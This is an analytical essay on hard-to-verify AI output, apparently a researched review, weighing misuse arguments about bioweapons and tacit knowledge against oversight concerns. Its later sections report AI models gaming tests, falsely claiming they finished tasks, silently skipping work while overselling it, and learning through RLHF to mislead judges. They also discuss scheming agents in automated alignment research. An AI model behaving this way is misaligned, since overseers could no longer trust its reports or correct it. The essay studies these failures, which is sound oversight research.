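# Does Hard-to-Verify AI Output Reduce Risk or Undermine Oversight?

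## What makes AI output hard to check, and for whom

AI systems increasingly produce work that its recipients cannot easily check, such as laboratory advice, long proofs, research findings, and assessments of whether another AI system is safe. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how this affects the risks of AI. Some think it limits harm, because people gain little from an answer if they cannot tell whether it is right. Others think it increases the danger, because the people responsible for AI systems cannot correct errors they cannot see. Still others think methods of checking can keep up. Each view depends on what "hard to check" means, and the phrase covers several different situations.

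The dispute would matter less if AI systems reliably reported the flaws in their own work. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that current systems often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they have not. He bases this on his own experience rather than on measurements. He saw these faults mostly on larger and harder tasks, which also give a reader the most to check.

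### Generation and verification

Generation means producing a candidate answer, design, proof or plan. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a candidate is correct or good enough to act on. The two can take very different amounts of work. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions, while confirming the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

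How large the gap is depends on the exact claim. Take the number 8,053, which has no factors apart from 1 and itself. To confirm this by the same schoolbook method, a checker must try all 24 primes up to 89, because any pair of factors would include one no larger than the square root, about 89.7. Here checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. (Mathematicians have quicker tests, but most people do not know them.)

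In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes how tasks differ in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. In Wei's most extreme case, anyone can write "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a few seconds, but finding out whether the diet benefits the general population would take years. The claim that a future AI system is safe is even harder to check. Its developers can test earlier systems, or watch the new one under controlled conditions, but they must then judge what the results imply for situations they have not tried. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that checking is usually easier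 than doing, just as choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one, though he allows for exceptions from cryptography.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a piece of code. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) presents an extreme case, in which each puzzle is a short computer program and a solution is any input that makes the program return "True". A checker only has to run the program. Somebody still had to write it, though, and for most questions outside programming nobody knows how to write such a program.

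Yegon Kim draws a useful distinction here in *Rethinking Verifiability*. An answer key is privileged information: checkers who lack it cannot produce it from the problem and the proposed solution, and without it, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Other help is merely auxiliary. A model can show its working, write its own test cases or criticise its own solution, and all of this comes from material that the checker already has. Kim puts the point in terms of information theory. Call the problem *x*, the proposed solution *y*, the verdict on its correctness *v* and the extra notes *z*. Since *x* and *y* together settle *v*, the notes cannot tell a checker more about *v* than the solution already does:

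I(*z*; *v* | *x*) ≤ I(*y*; *v* | *x*)

where I stands for the information that one quantity carries about another, given the problem. A checker with unlimited time would therefore gain nothing from the notes. People have limited time, and good notes spare them long computations. In Kim's account this is roughly what scalable oversight amounts to, meaning methods that help a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable AI system.

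### Five sources of difficulty

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of work checking takes. In *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), Mochen Yang counts checking as laborious when it takes nearly as much work as the task itself. Being sure of a translation, for example, more or less requires translating the passage again. Yang also imagines a model that extracts one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files, some of which contain the table only as a blurry image. Anyone could check a single number by opening the file, but nobody will check all million. Checking a random sample of a thousand would give a fair estimate of the error rate, which may be enough for some purposes, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining entries are wrong. Yang doubts that a second language model solves the problem, because if checking is as hard as doing the task, there is little reason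 to trust the second model more than the first.

Other checks take too long, whatever the budget. The diet and a ten-year forecast can eventually be checked against what happens, but anyone who has to decide this month must do so without knowing the outcome.

Some AI output is quick to check, but only for the few people with the right expertise. A specialist may spot the gap in a proof within an hour, while an intelligent outsider could read it for a month and find nothing wrong. In such cases, checking the output depends on whether the person who has it can find, recognise and afford a specialist.

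Some work has no agreed standard of success, which is why Yang leaves poems and paintings out of the discussion. This is a bigger problem when something depends on the judgement, such as what a research paper implies or whether a company has written a good statement of its culture. Charlie Griffin, a researcher who wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a company might later judge such a statement by its effect on profit. That measure is slow and noisy, but it is some improvement on having no standard.

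Finally, the only decisive way to check an AI's output may be to act on it, which may be dangerous. Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die if it doesn't. An experiment in a petri dish puts nobody at risk, but it may not predict what the drug does in a body. Medicine has a sequence of trials between these two, but Griffin doubts that an equivalent exists for highly capable AI systems.

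These difficulties need different remedies. More money or cheaper labour helps with checking the million files but does almost nothing for the ten-year forecast. Training more specialists will not make them agree on a standard. Many outputs also present more than one difficulty. A safety assessment of a new AI system, for example, may need rare expertise, rest on contested judgements, and concern behaviour that is too dangerous to trigger deliberately.

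A task can also look hard to check only because the models attempting it are weak. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher on the forum LessWrong asked 12 models released over three years to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked uncheckable. Partial progress became measurable once models came closer. One task cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason to be cautious about any permanent list of things that nobody can check.

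### One protocol, four readers

Output is hard to verify when a given person cannot check it reliably without unacceptable cost, delay or danger. The same laboratory protocol can therefore be hard for one person to verify but not for another.

Suppose an AI system writes instructions for purifying a harmless enzyme that carries a chemical tag that sticks to nickel. In the correct procedure, the user pours a cell extract through a column of nickel-coated beads, washes off everything else with a weak solution of imidazole, and then releases the enzyme with a strong one. The AI's instructions are correct except that they call for the strong solution at the washing step, so most of the enzyme runs off with the waste.

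To a novice reading a protocol for purifying an enzyme, a wrong concentration in the wash step looks like any other number. If the novice tries the protocol, the final tube turns out almost empty, but they cannot tell whether to blame the instructions, the chemicals or their own technique. This is partly because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. An experienced biochemist would probably notice the wrong concentration on a first reading. If not, they would test the liquid from the wash, find the enzyme there and correct the step the same afternoon.

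The overseer is the person or body responsible for judging an AI system's work and correcting the system. In this case it might be an employee of the company that built the model, who has to decide whether its laboratory advice is sound. This person has thousands of protocols to judge and may have no training in biochemistry. They can pay a biochemist to review a sample, or compare some of the answers with published methods. To correct the system, they need to know where and how often it goes wrong, not only whether a particular enzyme came out pure.

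An attacker, someone who deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, might want a different product made with a different protocol. Attackers may have the novice's skill or the expert's. Unlike the overseer, they need something that works once and have no use for an error rate. But an attacker can't safely show the protocol to a colleague, and buying materials for repeated attempts may draw attention. The same mistake can therefore be obvious to one reader, invisible to another, and discoverable by the other two with some effort or risk.

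Researchers can use the fact that some people are better than others at checking the same output. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, proposes experiments on tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a layperson cannot. The experimenters treat the specialist's verdict as the correct answer and measure how much closer a given method of assistance brings the layperson to it.

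### Opaque models and uncheckable outputs

Understanding how a model reaches its answers is different from being able to tell whether they are right, though people often confuse the two. Even if a neural network with billions of parameters is opaque, one multiplication is enough to check its answer that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Similarly, if a model writes a proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, Lean can check it however the model produced it. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes many solutions and keeps those that score best, relies on this kind of checking. One of Wei's examples is a problem of the kind AlphaEvolve works on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size, and a proposed arrangement can be measured without knowing where it came from.

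Output can also be easy to follow but hard to check. Anyone can follow each step of a spreadsheet that forecasts the price of oil in 2050 with five lines of arithmetic, but they would have to wait until 2050 to check the forecast.

A model's opacity becomes a serious problem when its output is hard to check. An overseer who cannot judge an answer directly may try to judge the process behind it, for example by looking at how the model behaves on questions with known answers or by examining its internal computations. Opacity makes the second method difficult.

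### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Much of the literature sorts tasks into crisp and fuzzy, terms that Bowkis and colleagues take from a 2024 essay by Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Tasks without such criteria are fuzzy. Most work lies between the two, and tasks that look crisp often contain fuzzy decisions. For instance, someone who tests an AI system by trying to provoke bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, and how to interpret what the system did.

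Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. People find it difficult to state exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one at once. Bowkis and colleagues therefore use a separate name, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Adding reviewers does not fix systematic flaws. Unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out, but a larger panel will repeat a shared mistake with more confidence. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

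Nor does crisp mean easy to check. Each number in Yang's million files is either right or wrong, and the cost of checking them all is still prohibitive. Usage also varies between authors: Griffin suggests that the lack of a safe way to observe outcomes may be part of what makes some tasks fuzzy, which folds danger into a term that Bowkis and colleagues define by the absence of clear criteria. For research in particular, Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) offers a rougher ordering by difficulty of evaluation. Work that aims to raise a measured score is the easiest to evaluate, ordinary experimental science comes next, and conceptual research is the hardest. (Alignment is the property of an AI system that it pursues what its developers and users intend.)

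### How checking enters training

Developers also rely on checking to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can do the scoring if there is an answer key or a set of tests. The key is necessary only during training. Developers hope that the model will apply the skill to problems for which nobody has a key, and Wei even claims that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

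When a task has no answer key, developers rely on people to compare or grade the model's answers. Raters' time is expensive, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. Kim notes that in the most common form of this method, the reward model receives only the answer and none of the supporting material that a careful human checker might consult. The score is therefore a proxy for the raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for correctness.

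Human judges can almost always tell whether an AI has correctly recognised a bus, but on hard-to-supervise tasks their approval is a less reliable sign that the work is correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on such tasks favours work that looks correct to the judges, so the remaining errors resemble those the judges miss.

Scores assigned by a program are proxies too, since code can pass tests without doing its job. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own reports on two April 2026 models. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed the task in 29% of samples. Evaluators know that any claim of success on an impossible task is false, but a user with an ordinary task has to inspect the work to find out whether such a claim is true.

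## The view that uncheckable output limits misuse

The argument that hard-to-verify output limits harm is about misuse, which is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Its supporters compare AI systems with the resources attackers already have, such as the internet. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with those resources, so an answer anyone could find in a textbook provides no uplift.

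### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A seriously harmful project, such as building a biological weapon, needs many steps to go right, and one failure can ruin the rest.
2. AI systems give a mixture of correct and false advice about those steps.
3. A user without expertise cannot tell which advice is correct.
4. Testing the advice takes time and money, and it may injure the user or attract the police.
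5. AI output therefore adds little to what such a user can actually do.

Different writers hold different parts of this view. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley comes closest to the whole in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, though she writes only about biological weapons and does not connect her points into a single argument. She argues that turning a dangerous organism into a weapon takes further stages of development, each of which needs different skills and brings new chances of failure. She also points to experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors that a non-expert could not have identified. Even experts, she argues, would have to validate the advice in a laboratory, which is harder for covert programmes because precautions against detection also hinder learning.

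In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) support the first step and reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They say that the information a would-be bioterrorist might request is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials and doing the work. If information was never the main obstacle, even flawless information would add little.

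There is some evidence that attackers get worse answers than other users. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that answers obtained by bypassing a model's safeguards were often less accurate, by up to 92% in one test.

Checking the AI's advice could matter a lot when a project has many steps. Suppose there are *n* steps, and the advice on each is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all the advice is correct is *p*ⁿ, which is about 36% for 20 steps at 95% accuracy. An expert who finds and fixes nine out of ten errors raises the accuracy of each step to 99.5%, and the chance for the whole project to about 90%. A novice who can't check the advice still has a 36% chance, and when the project fails, the error could be in any of the 20 steps, or in any of 190 possible pairs if two steps are wrong.

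Real projects are messier than this, since some errors do no harm and others show up early. But the calculation also shows that the argument's second step depends on the accuracy of particular models and becomes weaker as they improve. If a better model gives correct advice 99.5% of the time, the novice has the same 90% chance without checking anything. A lasting defence of the argument needs some obstacle that would remain even if the advice were correct.

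### Written instructions and practical skill

Scholars of weapons programmes think tacit knowledge is such an obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people who write a protocol may not know they have the skills it leaves out.

Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it, then sent samples and extensive protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Even then, they needed three more years of experiments to adapt the procedure to the plant, the local conditions and the knowledge available on site. It took five years to produce the weapon, and the result differed from the original design. The Stepnogorsk staff had state backing and far better instructions than an outsider could expect.

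In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Abi Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. Novices in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to find out why their work had failed, if they ever did. Olvera also discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Each step might have looked right on paper, but the cult's specialists had no experience with those particular steps.

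These historical cases show that money, specialists and documents may not be enough, but there are too few of them to establish how often attackers will fail. One reader of Olvera's essay, who reports having worked with DNA, called its account of tacit knowledge slightly exaggerated and the cult unusually incompetent. The Soviet plant had only documents to work from until the visitors arrived, whereas an AI system can answer questions about a failed attempt. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that such answers may also be wrong, and that novices are no better at judging troubleshooting advice than at judging the original protocol.

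Tacit knowledge helps people notice wrong instructions and carry out correct ones, but only the first involves checking. If AI systems stopped making mistakes, novices would no longer need to catch them, but they would still need the skill to do the work. The history of weapons programmes therefore supports the conclusion that AI adds little, but it does not show that hard-to-verify output is the reason.

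Olvera also does not expect the barrier to last forever. Well-funded laboratories already run automated systems that reproduce some of the small judgements experienced scientists make. For now, experts must recalibrate these systems for each new procedure. But even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make such expertise easier to transfer.

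### RAND's objection

Others think the barrier is already much lower. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

Brent and McKelvey begin with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. They combine this case with past efforts to document laboratory procedures in virology, and identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology task. They report that the models gave accurate guidance, and conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards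 biological weapons.

If they are right, much of what people call tacit knowledge is only knowledge that nobody has written down, and an AI system could supply it on request, as an experienced colleague would. The accuracy they report is also evidence against the second step of the argument, and AI developers have released much more capable models since 2024.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the best reply, although she does not name RAND. She thinks analysts who expect AI to overcome the barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of tips that someone could put into words. She agrees that some of it is like this, but people also have personal skills that they use without noticing and pass on only by working side by side for a long time. A team has communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. There is also knowledge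 in an organisation's habits and division of labour. In her view, anyone who wants to reproduce past work or adapt it to a new purpose needs all these kinds of knowledge, and no individual can have them all.

This reply is strong against the dialogues with AI models. Accurate text is evidence about the first kind of knowledge, the kind that can be put into words. The researchers also judged the text's accuracy themselves, while the argument concerns people who could not do so. The reply is weaker against the Norwegian case, because one determined person should not have been able to build the explosive if every difficult project required communal and organisational knowledge. However, he worked with chemicals rather than living organisms, and a single success does not show how many others tried and failed.

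The two sides may therefore disagree more about which projects need which kinds of tacit knowledge than about what it is. A large programme that has to coordinate several stages is closer to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples, while a small project with one or two difficult stages is closer to RAND's. Trials that give novices AI help with real laboratory work are more relevant to judging where a particular threat falls than further conversations with AI models, because a transcript cannot show skill that cannot be put into words.

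Both sides criticize the usual tests of AI models. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks built around the elements of success they identify, because they think current ones miss what models can do. Olvera objects that most tests measure textbook knowledge, so they may exaggerate the danger today and would not detect it if AI systems began to supply practical skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather watch working scientists use AI and record where they get stuck.

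### Unpredictable mistakes

A more mathematical argument concerns whether attackers can depend on an AI system. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) consider a model trained to respond safely to requests for harmful help. They ask whether anyone can predict how far the model will depart from the safe response.

They treat writing a response as a series of yes-or-no predictions. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model predicts whether it belongs to the safest response available. The number of mistakes is

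*M* = Σₜ 1[*A*(*Z*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ) ≠ *C*\*(*z*ₜ)]

Here *z*ₜ is the candidate token at position *t*, *Z*ₜ₋₁ is the response so far, *A* is the model's prediction, and *C*\* is the correct answer according to the safest response. The bracket equals 1 when *A* and *C*\* disagree and 0 when they agree.

In the worst case, *M* for the best possible learner equals a quantity called the Littlestone dimension. For example, suppose a player has to guess the answers to questions about a hidden number from 1 to 8, such as whether it is 4 or less, and hears the true answer after each guess. A sensible player always chooses the answer that fits more of the remaining numbers. Each wrong guess then removes at least half of them, so the player can be wrong at most three times, as 8 possibilities become 4, then 2, then 1. A hostile questioner who settles on the number only at the end can force all three mistakes,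 so the Littlestone dimension of this game is 3.

The calculation is easy for eight numbers but not for a huge collection of possible responses. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no efficient algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor in every case. Their proof assumes that certain logic problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that before the model responds, neither honest nor malicious users can efficiently predict how many mistakes it will make. They call this "safety symmetry" and think it favours honest users, who benefit from the developers' testing and repairs, while attackers cannot plan on a particular failure.

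The result holds only if users can access the model solely through prompts, so it does not cover attackers who can retrain the model. Users may look up whether a given token occurs in a safe response, but they must not know the responses themselves. Spelda and Stritecky show why with a harmless question whose preferred answer they knew. When they gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a document containing that answer, they correctly predicted how each model's response would begin. They also used their knowledge of the answer to make GPT-4o contradict it. The protection therefore depends on keeping the safe responses secret, and they accept that attacks remain possible.

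Manurangsi and Rubinstein's theorem also may not apply to actual AI systems. It concerns the worst case, and many collections of responses could still be easy to analyse. To show that attackers face a hard problem, Spelda and Stritecky assume that the safe responses have the structure of the hard cases, but they do not establish this for any commercial model.

Even if Spelda and Stritecky's theorem were true, it concerns whether people can predict a model's response, which is different from whether they can check it. Nobody can predict the roll of a die, but anyone can read the result. A model might also give the same ten-year forecast every time without making it any easier to check. Spelda and Stritecky assume that someone can inspect the response afterwards, and attackers who could recognise a useful answer could ask repeatedly until they got one. Unpredictability is a serious obstacle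 mainly for attackers who cannot recognise a useful answer, so the theorem's relevance to misuse depends on the third step of the argument, which the theorem does not support.

"Mistake" here means a departure from the safe response, not a factual error, so an accurate answer to a harmful question would count as one. The theorem implies that attackers will find it harder to plan on getting such an answer, but not that the answer will be less useful once they have it.

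### Slow adoption where errors are costly

A broader reason to expect limited harm is that organisations are slow to rely on tools whose errors are serious and hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most used simple methods that were decades old, and none used the kind of neural network behind current chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave outside testing.

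Their example from medicine is a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had already made.

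Developers also learn more slowly where errors are harmful. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, and the games it lost did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

The authors have kept this position as AI has advanced, with one qualification. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends it "unless and until" past patterns break, for example through AI systems that automate AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI capabilities do. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan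 says that many bottlenecks separate capabilities from their effects, "both good and bad".

Narayanan and Kapoor say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption, so slow adoption does not imply that attackers will be slow as well. A criminal does not have to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and answer for mistakes as a hospital does. Slow adoption mainly limits accidents, such as those that would follow if many hospitals relied on a faulty tool at once.

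Their case about misuse rests instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They recommend defences at the points where attacks happen, such as filters against phishing (deceptive emails sent to steal information) and screening of purchases that could contribute to a biological weapon. These can work even if the attacker has a perfect AI assistant. The strength of the five-step argument also depends on the kind of misuse. In phishing, a criminal can send a thousand messages and see who responds, so testing takes little effort and one success may be enough.

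Slow adoption may affect the largest covert programmes to some extent, since they are organisations too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force these programmes to buy equipment from many sources, that the parts may not fit together, and that the resulting experiments expose gaps in their knowledge. A lone attacker has no departments to coordinate but can't draw on anyone else's expertise.

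### Harms outside the argument

All five steps concern a person who wants to do harm and needs correct instructions. The conclusion does not extend to people who mean no harm and act on an answer without checking it. False advice usually makes a would-be weapon-maker's project fail, which is better for everyone else, but false advice about a medicine can harm a patient who follows it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice as a separate problem in their 2024 essay.

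The argument also leaves out harm that AI systems cause directly. It assumes that the AI gives advice and a person carries it out, so the person's ignorance limits the harm. If an AI system can carry out the work, test the results and correct its own errors, its user doesn't need to understand the work. And if the system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, it can cause harm without a malicious user.

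*AI as Normal Technology* treats catastrophes of this last kind as speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people would give an AI system control over consequential decisions only after it had performed reliably in less important work, and that a system with bad judgement would fail at that stage. This safeguard works only if the people evaluating the system can tell good performance from bad.

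## The view that uncheckable output weakens oversight

Those who worry most about overseers think that hard-to-verify output makes AI more dangerous, because an overseer who cannot check an AI system's work may approve it when it is wrong, and other people then rely on the approval. They think it becomes even more dangerous once AI systems do much of the work of deciding whether other AI systems are safe. Hard-to-verify output can also prevent harm, since someone who wants to build a weapon and cannot check an AI system's advice may fail because the advice is wrong.

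### Plans that people could not have made

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, claimed in 2022 that no output of a highly capable AI system is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. The claim is point 30 in a list of his reasons for pessimism.

Yudkowsky uses "saving the world" to mean stopping every other developer from building an AI system that destroys it, which he calls a pivotal act. His example is burning all GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, and he thinks it slightly overstates the power required. People cannot do anything like this today, so an AI system that could would have to use facts that people do not know. But people who lack those facts cannot work out what the system's plan would do. He argues that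 if they could follow the plan completely, the system would be weaker than people in that field and could not carry out a pivotal act.

Elsewhere in the list he imagines showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on laws of physics they have never heard of.

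The argument depends on a step from "people could not have made this plan" to "people cannot check this plan", and that kind of step often fails. People can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, for example, even if they could not have found them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that checking is usually much easier than producing. Still, a plan is harder to check than a multiplication, because it has many consequences and the checker has to rule out all the disastrous ones. Nobody can safely try out a plan that might kill everyone, whereas the person in the thirteenth century could build the machine and feel the cold air.

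Point 30 also matters most if safety requires a single decisive act. Someone who expects safety to come from thousands of ordinary research results could accept Yudkowsky's claim and still hope to check each one.

### Safety assessments without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a hope of this kind. Several researchers have proposed that AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, should take over a growing share of alignment research. In a simplified version of the plan, developers begin with Agent 0, which is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Agent 0 and human researchers study Agent 1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope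 is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can align it.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on a case where the plan fails even though the agents doing the research are not scheming, because the assessment they help to produce is convincing but wrong. The developers then deploy a dangerous agent, believing they have shown it to be safe, and that agent helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could turn out to be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next agent, in which case the developers would know.

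Errors can enter in two places. An output-level failure is an error in a single piece of research, such as an experiment that seems to measure honesty but measures something else. In an aggregation-level failure, each piece is right within its stated uncertainty, but the team combines them wrongly and becomes too confident.

Safety research depends on judgements that people are bad at making. Developers have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty or signals inside the neural network, and someone must then judge how reliable each proxy is.

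Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of these judgements in the early stages. Later, agents would invent research methods and write safety assessments, while people acted more like a funding body reading its grant holders' reports. Agents might also design the measures that other agents try to score well on. An unnoticed flaw in such a measure would affect every study that used it.

### How training on approval leaves hidden errors

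The paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. The reason with the most evidence is that developers train AI systems on human approval.

Suppose a model produces many pieces of work, some with errors. When reviewers notice an error, they give the work a low score, and training makes the model less likely to produce anything like it. When they miss an error, the work scores as well as correct work, so training does nothing to discourage the error. After many rounds, the errors that reviewers notice are mostly gone, and the ones they miss remain.

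Some invented numbers illustrate this. At first, 80% of the model's work is correct, 10% contains an obvious error and 10% contains a subtle one. Reviewers approve all the correct work, 10% of the work with obvious errors and 90% of the work with subtle ones. Each round of training scales the share of each kind of work in proportion to its approval rate. After two rounds, the share of work with errors has fallen from 20% to about 9%. But nearly all the remaining errors are subtle, so reviewers catch only about one in nine, down from one in two.

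In this example the model has at least become more accurate. That changes if reviewers sometimes reject correct work, perhaps because it includes caveats or is hard to follow. If they approve only 70% of correct work and everything else stays the same, work with subtle errors becomes the most likely to be approved. After ten rounds, the approval rate has risen from 66% to 82%, while the share of correct work has fallen from 80% to 39%. An overseer who saw only the approval rate would think training was going well.

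Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human approval. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew the right answers, but the judges did not. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests and run the code.

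The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar answers and once with a general reward model based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

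| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

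The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing. The question-answering models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments around subtle mistakes. The programming model made fewer of the errors people usually look for, and its code became harder to read. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

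The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and developers have since released far more capable ones. The time limits also matter, since few people can read a passage of that length in three minutes. Judges with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But the limits were the same before and after training, so they alone cannot explain why the judges got worse.

### Overselling in current systems

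Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes a similar pattern in much newer systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thinks that in hard-to-check work, AI systems are improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good. He would think a project was going well, then find out that the AI had achieved much less than it seemed. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and try some further experiments, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. It tended to skip the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail. Its reports often included long lists of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks.

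Greenblatt also asked separate copies of the AI to review the work. This gave a reasonable picture in simple cases, but the reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and even then some write-ups misled them. High review scores could be a poor sign of progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better.

Greenblatt suspects that the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, and he does not think the systems are deliberately sabotaging his work. His account is close to the case that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The important difference is that when Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not. Asking would not expose an error that the model had also missed.

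Greenblatt warns that his use of AI is unusual. He often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see less of this behaviour. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding system, Codex, oversold its work less. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would greatly decrease within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He expects similar behaviour to continue on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

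Developers' own tests support part of this account, but the two figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite need context. One is from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Apollo found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples of a single impossible programming task. Two earlier models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, made the same false claim in 7% and 10% of samples. But GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests for covert action.

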